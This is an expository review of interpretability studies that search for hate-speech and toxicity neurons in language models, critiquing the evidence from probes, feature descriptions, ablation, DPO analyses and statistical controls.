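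Even a neuron that did well on all of HateCheck would need further testing. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent. HateCheck's texts average nine words, and a test with 140 texts may contain only about 20 different sentences, each repeated for seven groups. Researchers also cannot repeat every test in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

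### A direction built from slurs

There is less evidence from inside models. *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech via Light-Weight Dimension Projection* (Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam, 2023) studied DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and looked for a direction in its internal states rather than for single neurons. The researchers chose 15 slurs, mostly from Hatebase, and paired each with a neutral name for the same group. For every term, they took ten Reddit comments containing it and averaged the model's vectors for the term over all layers and comments. They then subtracted each neutral term's average from that of its paired slur, and called the mean of the 15 differences the "hate dimension". The method classifies a new word as hateful if its vector points along this direction and as neutral if it points the other way.

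The direction worked well on words like those it was built from. Its accuracy was 0.90 on 70 other slurs and neutral terms, and 0.77 on 100 words for people taken from Twitter and Gab posts. On 100 nouns of all kinds, accuracy fell to 0.55, below the 0.62 that calling every word neutral would have scored. The direction flagged 53% of the hateful occurrences of these nouns and 44% of the neutral ones.

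The errors are more informative than the totals. The direction wrongly flagged "tweets", "propaganda" and "lmao". The largest group of misses consisted of words such as "refugee" and "homosexuals", which annotators had marked as part of what made a post hateful. The direction treated these words as neutral, which they are on their own, so it does more than detect mentions of minority groups. Hoeken and colleagues subtracted a neutral name for the same group from each slur, which seems to have removed much of the topic and kept the insult.

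The direction also detected two terms that aren't ordinary slurs: one that mocks the Holocaust as a hoax and doesn't refer to a person, and "fruit", in posts that used it as an insult for gay people. "Fruit" is better evidence that the direction responds to meaning, because the word is usually harmless and the direction must have picked up something from the rest of the post. But these are isolated examples from a test in which the direction did poorly overall.

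The choice of pairs mattered here as well. With only the six pairs for nationality and ethnicity, the direction correctly classified 95% of hateful words for people, up from 86%, but only 51% of neutral ones, down from 66%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so reporting that figure alone would have hidden the difference.

Hoeken and colleagues also built the direction from comments in a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned, and accuracy stayed at 0.77. They take this to confirm that slurs mean the same thing in every context. The test is too weak to show this because it compares averages over two sources of comments, and averaging would tend to hide any difference between slurs used as insults and slurs that are quoted. They say that non-derogatory use within a group still needs to be tested.

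### Text about hate and hateful text

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one in the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small as "references to hate crimes and hate speech". It looks more like a feature for the word "hate" and what usually follows it than a hate speech detector. The tokens it promotes most include "ful", "fully" and "fulness", which turn "hate" into "hateful", "hatefully" and "hatefulness". Others are "crimes", "vengeance" and "prejudice", and there are no slurs in the top ten.

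A feature two layers further up, described as "phrases related to racism and discrimination", promotes the words "slurs", "stereotypes", "bigot", "racist" and "jokes", according to Neuronpedia. This is the vocabulary of someone reporting or criticising racism. A news story about a person abusing their neighbours may well use the word "slurs", which the abuser would rarely use for their own words. A feature can therefore respond strongly to text about hate while hardly responding to hateful text.

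The promoted words show only what each feature makes the model more likely to output, so either feature might also fire on abuse. The descriptions can't settle this, because the language model that writes them sees only tokens and the feature's activations, which here came from a general collection of web pages. It doesn't have to compare abuse with reports of abuse. For the first feature, a different language model had written "words related to hatred and hate crimes", which fits the promoted tokens better and doesn't mention hate speech.

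Automatic descriptions of features can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Another example from Kantamneni and colleagues separates a word from its meaning more cleanly than any available for hate speech. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" scored 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contain "living room". When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire at all on the French phrase, so it was evidently tied to the English words. A hate feature could be tied to English slurs in the same way without its description showing this.

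### How readable is hate speech?

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's internal states for 113 classification tasks, one of which was to predict whether tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset were labelled "hate speech". The standard probe uses only the last token of a text. For 60 of the tasks, the researchers also tried a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows the AUROC of both probes on some of those 60 tasks.

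| Task | Last-token probe | Probe that weighs all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Sadness in tweets | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| Digestive disease in medical texts | 0.618 | 0.655 |
| Spam | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Clickbait | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The phrase "living room" | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probes detected hate speech much less well than spam, but better than sadness and digestive disease. The last row shows that a probe can detect a fixed phrase almost perfectly, so if the hate label followed from a short list of words, the probes should have scored closer to 1. However, detecting words helps unusually little here because the harmless tweets also came from a search for Hatebase terms. Noise in the labels may also have lowered the scores somewhat.

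However, the near-perfect scores don't prove understanding. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently by tracking text length. Research from 2025 found that probes for flagging malicious requests also rely on surface patterns and trigger words. A hate speech probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might therefore deserve more suspicion than one with 0.81, at least until someone has tested it on quoted slurs and neutral mentions.

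### Swear words or the names of groups?

Another approach starts from toxic output and works back to the words that led to it. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven language models prompts meant to draw out toxic text and kept the cases where the output had a toxicity score of at least 0.8. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributed by gradually changing the input from a neutral baseline to the real text. They then split the tokens into high- and low-contribution groups and sorted the high-contribution tokens by part of speech.

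Nouns were the largest class of high-contribution tokens, making up 25% of them in prompts and 34% in the models' continuations. Some were names of minority groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nouns for specific people or groups may matter alongside slurs and profanity, and that filters should check for them even in text without obvious swearing.

The figures don't show that group names matter more than swear words. The software that assigned parts of speech often classed swear words as nouns, so the 25% counted as nouns includes an unknown amount of profanity. The study doesn't report how common nouns were among all the tokens. If a quarter of all tokens in the prompts were nouns, a random selection would also be about 25% nouns. In one printed example, the names of two groups fell into the low-contribution set and a swear word into the high one. To compare the two kinds of word, the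 researchers would need to count them separately, or replace each with a neutral word and measure how much the toxicity falls.

### Are words good enough evidence?

One could object that this standard is unfair, because people also recognise hate speech largely by its words. Slurs are also more closely tied to hate speech than length or a sports team, which only happen to occur alongside it. Hoeken and colleagues cite Leopold Hess's 2021 survey of theories of slurs for a stronger version of this view. On this view, a slur demeans its target whatever the speaker intends, even when it appears in a negated or conditional sentence. For example, "He is not a [slur]" still insults the group, while "He is not a thief" insults nobody. If so, a neuron that fires on both "He is a [slur]" and its negation would be responding to part of what the sentences mean.

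There is good reason not to dismiss slur neurons as artefacts. The meaning of a sentence has to come from its words, so a model that recognises hate speech probably needs something that registers slurs along the way. This argument does not apply to neurons that fire on "Muslims" or "refugee", which are not slurs.

It is also less clear that every use of a slur is hate speech, even if every use offends someone. HateCheck labels reclaimed slurs as harmless, and its annotators agreed with nearly all of its labels. Most of this research uses definitions of hate speech that require an attack, and a gay man who applies a reclaimed slur to himself may not be attacking gay people, even if the word still carries an insult.

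Slurs also leave out much hateful language. In Hoeken and colleagues' test on mixed nouns, the slur direction missed 47% of the occurrences that annotators had marked as contributing to hate. Most often these were ordinary names for the people under attack, and the hatred came from what the writer said about the group. A neuron that fires on slurs in every context is worth reporting, but "slur neuron" would be a more accurate name for it than "hate neuron".

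## Does switching the neurons off show that the right ones were found?

After a search, researchers often switch off the neurons they found and look at what the model then writes. If it writes less hateful text, that is evidence that these neurons affected what this model wrote on these prompts, but it doesn't establish that the search found the right ones.

### Why toxicity can drop

A model may stop writing toxic text because it has stopped writing anything sensible. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Redefining Experts*. When they zeroed the neurons that an earlier method marks as toxicity experts in Llama 2, the share of toxic continuations fell from 11.13% to 0%. But perplexity rose from about 6 to more than 43,000, and the sample output in the paper is a jumble of word fragments.

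Even if the text stays fluent after the neurons are switched off, they may have little to do with hatred. Many insults begin with "you", so switching off neurons that promote "you" could reduce insults. It would also reduce compliments, but a test with only hostile prompts wouldn't show this.

Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose two neurons each add 2 points to the score of a slur, and the model writes the slur whenever its score reaches 2. Switching off either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the 2 points. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they control the output. For the same reason, finding one set of neurons that affects hateful text doesn't rule out another set that affects it as much.

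### Does preference training work by quieting toxic neurons?

A dispute about preference training shows how much these distinctions matter. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it tries to reduce the quantity

L = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

where r₊ is the log of how many times more probable the preferred continuation has become since training began, r₋ is the same for the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred continuation has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, then r₊ − r₋ is 1.39, and L is lower than at the start. The formula involves only the probabilities of texts. It leaves open which neurons change, so researchers have to look inside the trained model to find out.

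Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that searched for aggression neurons, did this for GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe on 561,808 Jigsaw comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using the last layer's internal state averaged over each comment. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. They therefore labelled a neuron toxic based on what it adds to the internal state, regardless of what makes it fire.

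These value vectors mostly promote swear words and general insults. Neuron 770 in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium promotes several swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". One neuron has "losers", "filthy" and "apes" near the top of its list, words that could be used in racist abuse but also in plenty of other abuse.

To check that the vectors matter, Lee and colleagues subtracted them one at a time from GPT-2's last internal state while the model continued 1,199 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. Subtracting neuron 770's value vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe lowered it to 0.245. GPT-2's most likely next word for "You are such a piece of" was "work" after neuron 770's vector was subtracted.

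Subtracting a neuron's vector at every token differs from ablating the neuron, which only removes what the neuron adds when it fires. If the vector points towards swear words, subtracting it makes swearing less likely even if the neuron never fires. The test therefore shows that the direction affects the output, but not how much the neuron contributes.

DPO lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208. The model's weights hardly moved and its toxic value vectors stayed almost identical, but the leading toxic neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues explain this as an "offset", in which tiny changes throughout GPT-2 add up and move the internal state past the regions where toxic neurons fire. In Llama 2, the gates shut the neurons off instead. On this account, the ability to write toxic text remains after DPO, and the researchers could bring it back by reactivating the toxic vectors.

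The neurons' activation did drop along with toxicity, but thousands of other neurons changed at the same time, and any of them could have caused the drop in toxicity.

### Testing the toxic neurons alone

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to isolate the effect of the toxic neurons. (Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, is also an author of this one.) They took each original model and set only these neurons to their average activations in the DPO-trained version. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, patching them should have produced most of its effect.

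Patching suits this question better than zeroing, because zero doesn't always mean "off". Many current activation functions let small negative values through. A neuron with an activation of −0.1 and a value vector that promotes swear words makes swearing slightly less likely, so setting the activation to zero would make swearing more likely. This is common in GPT-2 Medium, where 87% of neurons have a negative average activation, including most of the 100 whose value vectors best match the probe.

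Yang and colleagues labelled neurons as toxic in two ways. First, they trained a probe for each model on the Jigsaw comments and took the 256 value vectors nearest to it. Second, they asked GPT-4o whether any of the ten words nearest a value vector was toxic, such as a swear word, a slur or a sexual term. This gave a much smaller set, apparently chosen from the 256.

| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 neurons nearest the probe | Share from neurons with a toxic nearest word |
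|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545, 0.210 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496, 0.241 | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488, 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507, 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |

Patching the 256 neurons in Mistral lowered toxicity by 0.052, and DPO lowered it by 0.316, so the neurons account for 16.5% of DPO's effect. An earlier workshop version of the research, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, ablated the most toxic neurons and found a share of 31.8%. The share therefore depends on the test, but it is well under half in both versions.

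In GPT-2 Medium, switching off the 59 neurons whose nearest word is toxic has most of the effect of switching off the 256. In Mistral, switching off the 14 such neurons has almost no effect, so most of the effect seems to come from neurons whose nearest words look harmless, which someone choosing neurons by their words would have missed.

The word label requires only one toxic word among ten, so it also covers some odd cases. A Llama neuron that mainly promotes "waste", "trash", "garbage" and "junk" got the label. So did a Mistral neuron that promotes "girls", "women" and "dating" along with sexual terms. Researchers studying hate speech could easily mistake the Mistral neuron for one that encodes misogyny.

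The differences between models are harder to interpret because the 256 neurons make up 0.26% of GPT-2 Medium but only 0.06% of Llama. The training pairs, which Yang and colleagues reused from Lee and colleagues, are also a problem. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations by steering the model with GPT-2's own toxicity probe, so DPO trained GPT-2 away from texts made with the same probe that picked out the toxic neurons. This should have made those neurons look more important than they would with ordinary toxic text, but they still accounted for less than a quarter of the effect.

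Yang and colleagues' account of how DPO works is better supported, although the toxic neurons do contribute. In Llama, they make up 0.06% of the neurons but produced 3.1% of the effect, about 56 times their proportional share. It is less certain that they are special, because the paper's tables don't show the effect of patching 256 random neurons for comparison.

### Where the rest of the effect comes from

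To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron had moved the internal state towards or away from toxicity. For neuron i the change is

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − mᵢ′vᵢ′) · w / |w|

where m is the neuron's average activation, v its value vector, w the probe, and the prime marks values after DPO. A positive Δ means that the neuron now pushes less towards toxicity. Since the value vectors hardly change, nearly all of Δ comes from the activations. If a neuron's value vector scores 0.5 on the probe's direction and its activation falls by 0.1, Δ is 0.05. If the value vector scores −0.5 and the activation rises by 0.1, Δ is also 0.05.

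A neuron of the second kind contributes just as much as one of the first, but a search for neurons that promote toxic words would miss it. Yang and colleagues call its value vector anti-toxic. Some of these vectors are nearly opposite to a group of swear words, so their neurons suppress those words when their activation is positive.

DPO made 52% to 58% of the neurons in each model push less towards toxicity and the others push more. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net reduction. When the researchers patched all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, toxicity scores fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.138 in Mistral, lower than after DPO. In Llama and Gemma, the patch reduced toxicity slightly less than DPO did. As a check, the researchers patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, and toxicity rose in all four models.

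Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. They say the same four groups emerge in every model, but this would happen after any kind of training, because any neuron with a positive Δ must fall into one of the four. The evidence therefore has to come from the effect of patching them. They also found almost no correlation between how toxic a neuron's value vector is and how much DPO shifted its activation, and they describe the shifts as largely random. This fits poorly with the idea that DPO picks out toxic neurons.

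They then imitated DPO without any training. Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity, matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the originals. In one version, they replaced the probe with the difference between two lists of five words. The toxic list has four swear words and a crude insult, and the other has "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". When it changed 60% of the neurons, this version beat DPO in two models and came close in the other two.

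A list of ten words, none of them slurs, was enough to decide which way to adjust more than half the neurons in a model, and the adjustment worked. Success like this doesn't show that a method found the neurons for toxicity, because by that standard most of the network would count as toxicity neurons.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that toxicity may not be a single direction, and that hate speech may have its own. They tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, which promoted swear words, mild insults and sexual terms. The three directions gave conflicting labels, toxic or anti-toxic, for 74.7% of value vectors, close to the 75% expected if each label were chosen by a coin toss. Whether a typical neuron is labelled "toxic" therefore depends on which kind of toxicity the researcher measured, and none of these three kinds is hatred of a group.

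### Neurons that detect and neurons that produce

Shaik and colleagues distinguish detection experts, which are neurons that fire on toxic text, from generation experts, which are neurons that make the model write it. They argue that much earlier research confuses the two. AURA, for instance, selects detection experts to change what the model writes. If a model has to recognise abuse before it can respond to it properly, damping the neurons that recognise abuse could do harm.

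Ablation provides limited evidence about what a neuron detects. A neuron with a high AUROC for hateful posts may still detect hate speech well even if switching it off has no effect on the output. If switching it off does reduce hateful output, we learn little about whether the neuron responds to hateful meaning in the input.

Shaik and colleagues also doubt that single neurons detect toxicity reliably. They compared single neurons with whole layers, using English comments from Jigsaw and Chinese posts from the ToxiCN data set.

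| Data | Average AUROC, single neurons | Average AUROC, whole layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (English) | 0.547 | 0.633 |
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 0.569 | 0.610 |

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the paper doesn't specify which neurons the first column averages. The numbers would fit an average over the neurons that scored above 0.50, the usual cutoff for an expert. The 0.544 reported for BERT is too high to be an average over all its neurons. Only 11.13% of them scored above 0.50 on Jigsaw and only 3.68% scored above 0.55, so the overall average would be at most about 0.52 even if every neuron in the 3.68% had a perfect score. The reported figure is also too low to describe only the best neurons, since a model that size has thousands of neurons and many would score above 0.55.

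If so, the table compares the average expert neuron with a whole layer. Someone looking for hate neurons wants to know how good the best ones are, and an average can't show that.

The figure for layers is also hard to interpret. Shaik and colleagues divided each layer's vectors into two clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched the labels. An AUROC of 0.633 from this split means that the share of toxic comments that fell in one cluster was about 27 percentage points higher than the share of harmless comments that did. A probe trained on the labels would probably do much better. Lee and colleagues' probe was right 94% of the time, but that accuracy isn't comparable with an AUROC. In the Jigsaw data that Shaik and colleagues describe, 9.5% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right about 90% of the time.

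The paper gives too little attention to how few neurons scored above 0.50. If the neurons had nothing to do with toxicity, about half should do so by chance. In the four models tested on Jigsaw, only 11% to 23% did, so most neurons fired less strongly on toxic comments. Perhaps the toxic comments were shorter, which would lower the maximum activation of almost any neuron. A neuron that scores 0.3 separates the two sets as well as one that scores 0.7, but in the opposite direction, and the usual cutoff excludes it.

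Shaik and colleagues' own method changes the final matrix, which turns the internal state into word scores, rather than neurons. It splits the matrix into separate directions and weakens those that are most active just before toxic words. In Llama 2, this cut toxic continuations from 11.13% to 4.71% and raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. AURA cut them further, to 3.59%, but raised perplexity to 19.3. The researchers say their method leaves the model's ability to detect toxicity intact. Their evidence is that scores on algebra, logic and foreign policy questions barely changed, but those questions don't test whether the model still recognises toxic text.

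### Different neurons, same behaviour

If two methods find mostly different neurons and both sets work, neither set can be the only mechanism. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, an audit of methods for selecting neurons. They tried to make chat models refuse more harmful requests, including hateful ones, by switching off parts of the model, so they were adding refusal rather than removing hate.

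The researchers switched off rows of weight matrices, which include parts of the attention layers as well as feed-forward units. They gave each model 64 harmful requests with matching harmless ones, and compared the scores of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to estimate how much each row contributed to the difference. LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the rows. The researchers zeroed the rows that promoted compliance specifically with harmful requests, but spared those that mattered for language in general.

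Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 49% of hateful requests. The edits raised its refusal rates for hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, and it refused at most 8% of the matching harmless requests. Yet the top 1% of rows from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.03 to 0.06. This is six to twelve times what chance would give, but roughly nine in ten of the rows on each list were still missing from the other.

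The choice of rows matters, though. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. The refusal rate for hateful requests was 27% on average, compared with 81% when they zeroed the LRP rows in the same run. This rules out the explanation that any damage to those layers would have worked. They ran the control only for LRP and only on Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no equally good evidence that the rows chosen by integrated gradients were special.

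Both results can be true because many sets of rows in a model can work while vastly more don't. Eswar and colleagues say they tested whether a set is sufficient and whether it beats random rows, and they do not claim that it is necessary or unique. By the same reasoning, a successful ablation of hate neurons could justify calling them "a set of neurons that affects hateful output", but calling them "the hate neurons" would require evidence that other sets fail.

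The rows were not specific to hate either. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP rows for hate and for crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, so the two lists shared about 62% of their rows. Changing the method altered the set of rows far more than changing the topic from hate to crime. The edits also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points.

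The audit also qualifies the earlier findings about stable sets of neurons, because it shows that a search can return the same neurons every time without correctly identifying what they do. Ranking rows by their average activation gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128. But when the researchers zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important, perplexity rose to about 140,000, compared with 98 when the ranking came from integrated gradients. When the same kind of activation ranking was used to install refusal, refusals of hateful requests fell from 49% to 12%.

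### Relearning a removed concept

In the cases so far, the alternative neurons were already contributing when the ablation took place. Further training can also restore what a model has lost. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each fired on location names and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task, apparently leaving the zeroed neurons free to change again.

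In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915. Neurons in earlier layers had taken over much of the concept. Many of these neurons had originally responded to a similar concept and now responded to a mixture of the two.

The recovery isn't very surprising, since the retraining data contained location names, but its speed suggests that the rest of the model already held most of what it needed. Ablation had shown that DistilBERT was relying on the zeroed neurons at the time, but other neurons could take over their function. If hate speech behaves like location names, which nobody has shown, a model without its hate neurons could regain the ability to write hateful text if someone later trains it on data containing such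 text.

In DistilGPT2, even the claim that the zeroed neurons were the important ones is shaky. Zeroing the half that responded most to locations lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues say the larger drop matches their expectations, because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts that the task depends on. But if zeroing random neurons does more damage than zeroing the chosen ones, the search is very unlikely to have found the neurons that the model needed most.

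### When the same tool selects and judges

An ablation test is circular if the same criterion is used to select the neurons and to judge whether removing them worked. Suppose a researcher uses a list of swear words and slurs to find neurons, then counts how often the model writes a listed word. Before ablation, 60 out of 100 hateful continuations contain a listed word. Afterwards 10 do, and the researcher reports that hate speech has fallen by five sixths. But the model may have replaced "those [slur]s are thieves" with "those people are thieves", in which case all 100 continuations are still hateful. The test shows that the neurons affect the listed words, which the search had already established.

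Testing on examples that were also used in the search causes a milder form of the problem. Kavuri and colleagues did this when they tested NEAT on ten comments from the search. In the refusal audit, the selection method looked for words that open a refusal, and the classifier that judged the answers is also sensitive to such phrases. Eswar and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy both by learning only to begin its answers like a refusal. They reply that the edits also worked on 45 new categories of harmful request. This shows that the effect carries over to new topics, but the classifier could misjudge those answers for the same reason.

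The circularity is harder to see when different tools share a source. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on comments with Jigsaw's labels and measured the result with Perspective API, which Jigsaw helped to build. If both tools treat the names of minority groups as a sign of toxicity, as some classifiers trained on such comments have done, the search could find neurons that promote those names. Switching the neurons off would then make the model mention minorities less often, and Perspective would score its text as less toxic.

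## How can a finding about hate neurons be tested?

A neuron can rank highly for hate speech by luck, because a probe memorised some words, because of a few unusual posts, or because it responds to the words on the search list. Different tests detect these problems, and most reuse activations the researcher has already collected. Luck is the easiest to rule out, so it makes sense to test for it first.

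### How high can a useless neuron score?

A neuron that has nothing to do with hate speech has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but its score on a particular set of posts will usually land a little above or below that. With m hateful posts, n harmless ones and no ties, the standard deviation of the score is

s = √((m + n + 1) / 12mn)

With 50 posts of each kind, this is √(101/30,000), or 0.058, so about 95% of useless neurons score between 0.39 and 0.61.

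However, researchers report the best neurons out of many, and GPT-2 Large has 184,320. In a normal distribution, about one value in 184,320 lies more than 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best of that many independent useless neurons would therefore score about 0.5 + 4.4 × 0.058, or roughly 0.76, and around 50 would score above 0.70. A published top 100 with scores from 0.69 to 0.76 could consist entirely of useless neurons.

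| Hateful posts | Harmless posts | Standard deviation | Best of 184,320 useless neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.041 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 |

The second row shows that adding harmless posts can't make up for having too few hateful ones. The third row uses the numbers from Suau and colleagues' search, where luck could explain only fairly low scores.

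These figures are approximate because real neurons are correlated. If 184,320 neurons behave like 10,000 independent ones, the best useless neuron still reaches about 0.72 with 50 posts of each kind, so correlation lowers the best chance score only slightly. Correlation also means that when one neuron scores well by chance, the neurons that fire with it do too. Duplicate posts, or many posts by the same author, raise the best chance score because 50 such posts carry less information than 50 unrelated ones.

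### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how high the best neuron would score by chance. The researcher keeps the activations, assigns the labels "hateful" and "harmless" to the posts at random, repeats the search and records the highest AUROC. After 1,000 shuffles, a neuron passes if its real score beats the highest score from at least 950 of them. The activations don't change, so the neurons stay as correlated as they were and the researcher doesn't have to estimate that correlation. Duplicates should be kept together in the shuffle, as should posts by the same author.

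Passing this test rules out little besides luck. An ordinary shuffle breaks the label's link with words and length as well as with hatred, so a neuron that responds to slurs will pass easily, and so will one that responds to length if the hateful posts are longer.

Shuffling labels only within groups can keep some of those links. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore made controls by shuffling the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by about 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in the other.

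For hate speech, one could shuffle the labels separately among posts with a listed word and posts without one. Suppose 80 of 100 posts with a slur are hateful, as are 20 of 100 posts without one. A neuron that fires on exactly the posts with slurs has an AUROC of 0.80. After an ordinary shuffle it would score about 0.5, so the real score looks impressive. But if the labels move only within each group, 80 of the posts with slurs are still labelled hateful, so the neuron scores 0.80 after every shuffle and has no advantage over its control. A neuron that fires on exactly the hateful posts would score 1 with the real labels and about 0.68 after a within-group shuffle. The same method works for length or for the group a post mentions.

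### Control tasks for probes

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. English grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

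"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that isn't a transformer. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the randomly assigned ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the more flexible one could have got much of its accuracy from memorising.

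Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. If a study finds that early layers carry the most information about hate speech, the reason could likewise be that individual slurs are easier to identify there.

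Hate speech labels apply to whole posts, so the control task needs adapting. One could label each word on a slur list "hateful" or "harmless" by coin toss, then give each post the label of its first listed word. A probe that learns these labels almost as well as the real ones may be memorising words. Scoring a single neuron by AUROC involves no training, so shuffling the real labels is enough.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb in them, which makes the task unlike real language and easy for a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that probes a model through prompts got 74.5% of the random labels right. This made it the worst of the probes compared by the selectivity measure, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise.

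Low selectivity is therefore best treated as a warning. High selectivity doesn't prove that the model genuinely encodes the property, though Barez and colleagues take it to indicate this. A hate speech probe that relied on the length of a post would also be highly selective, because length predicts the real labels but not random ones.

An untrained network is another useful control, and Sajjad and colleagues report that researchers have already used random initialisation in neuron studies. Hewitt and Liang used random weights in just the layers that combine information from different words, and a linear probe still got 96.3% of parts of speech right. For hate neurons, researchers could repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If its best neurons score about as well as those in the trained model, the words in the post are enough to produce those scores, without anything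 the model has learned about how people use them.

### When a good probe hides a poor ranking

Researchers often check a ranking of neurons by training a probe on only the top ones and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages, mostly in a multilingual version of BERT. Here, too, a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output.

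They compared three rankings of neurons. One used the weights of a linear probe, one used a probe that assumes activations follow a normal distribution, and one used the difference between average activations. They then gave both probes each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking.

In nearly half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, top-ranked neurons outperformed random ones and random ones outperformed bottom-ranked ones, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The probe that assumes normally distributed activations was usually more accurate, but it was also less selective, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorising.

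A probe's 90% accuracy on 100 hate neurons is weak evidence by itself that they are the right 100, because even random neurons did well in Fan and colleagues' test. The researcher should also train the same probe on 100 random neurons and on the 100 lowest-ranked, then repeat all of this with a different kind of probe. The ranking passes if both kinds of probe are clearly more accurate on the top neurons than on the other two sets.

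Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons. They shifted activations from their average for one grammatical value towards their average for another, and counted a success only when the predicted word kept its stem and changed in the intended way. In a change of tense, for example, "makes" could become "made" but not "prepared". Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender succeeded for 37% of words and produced an error for 49%. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed only 1% of predictions, none of them in the intended way. Ranking neurons by the difference between their averages was mediocre for choosing a probe's neurons but usually the best way to find neurons the model used.

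A comparable standard for hate speech would count a continuation as a success only if it keeps the subject and drops the attack. If the original model insults a religious group, the altered one should write something harmless about the same group. Nonsense or a sudden change of topic would count as a failure.

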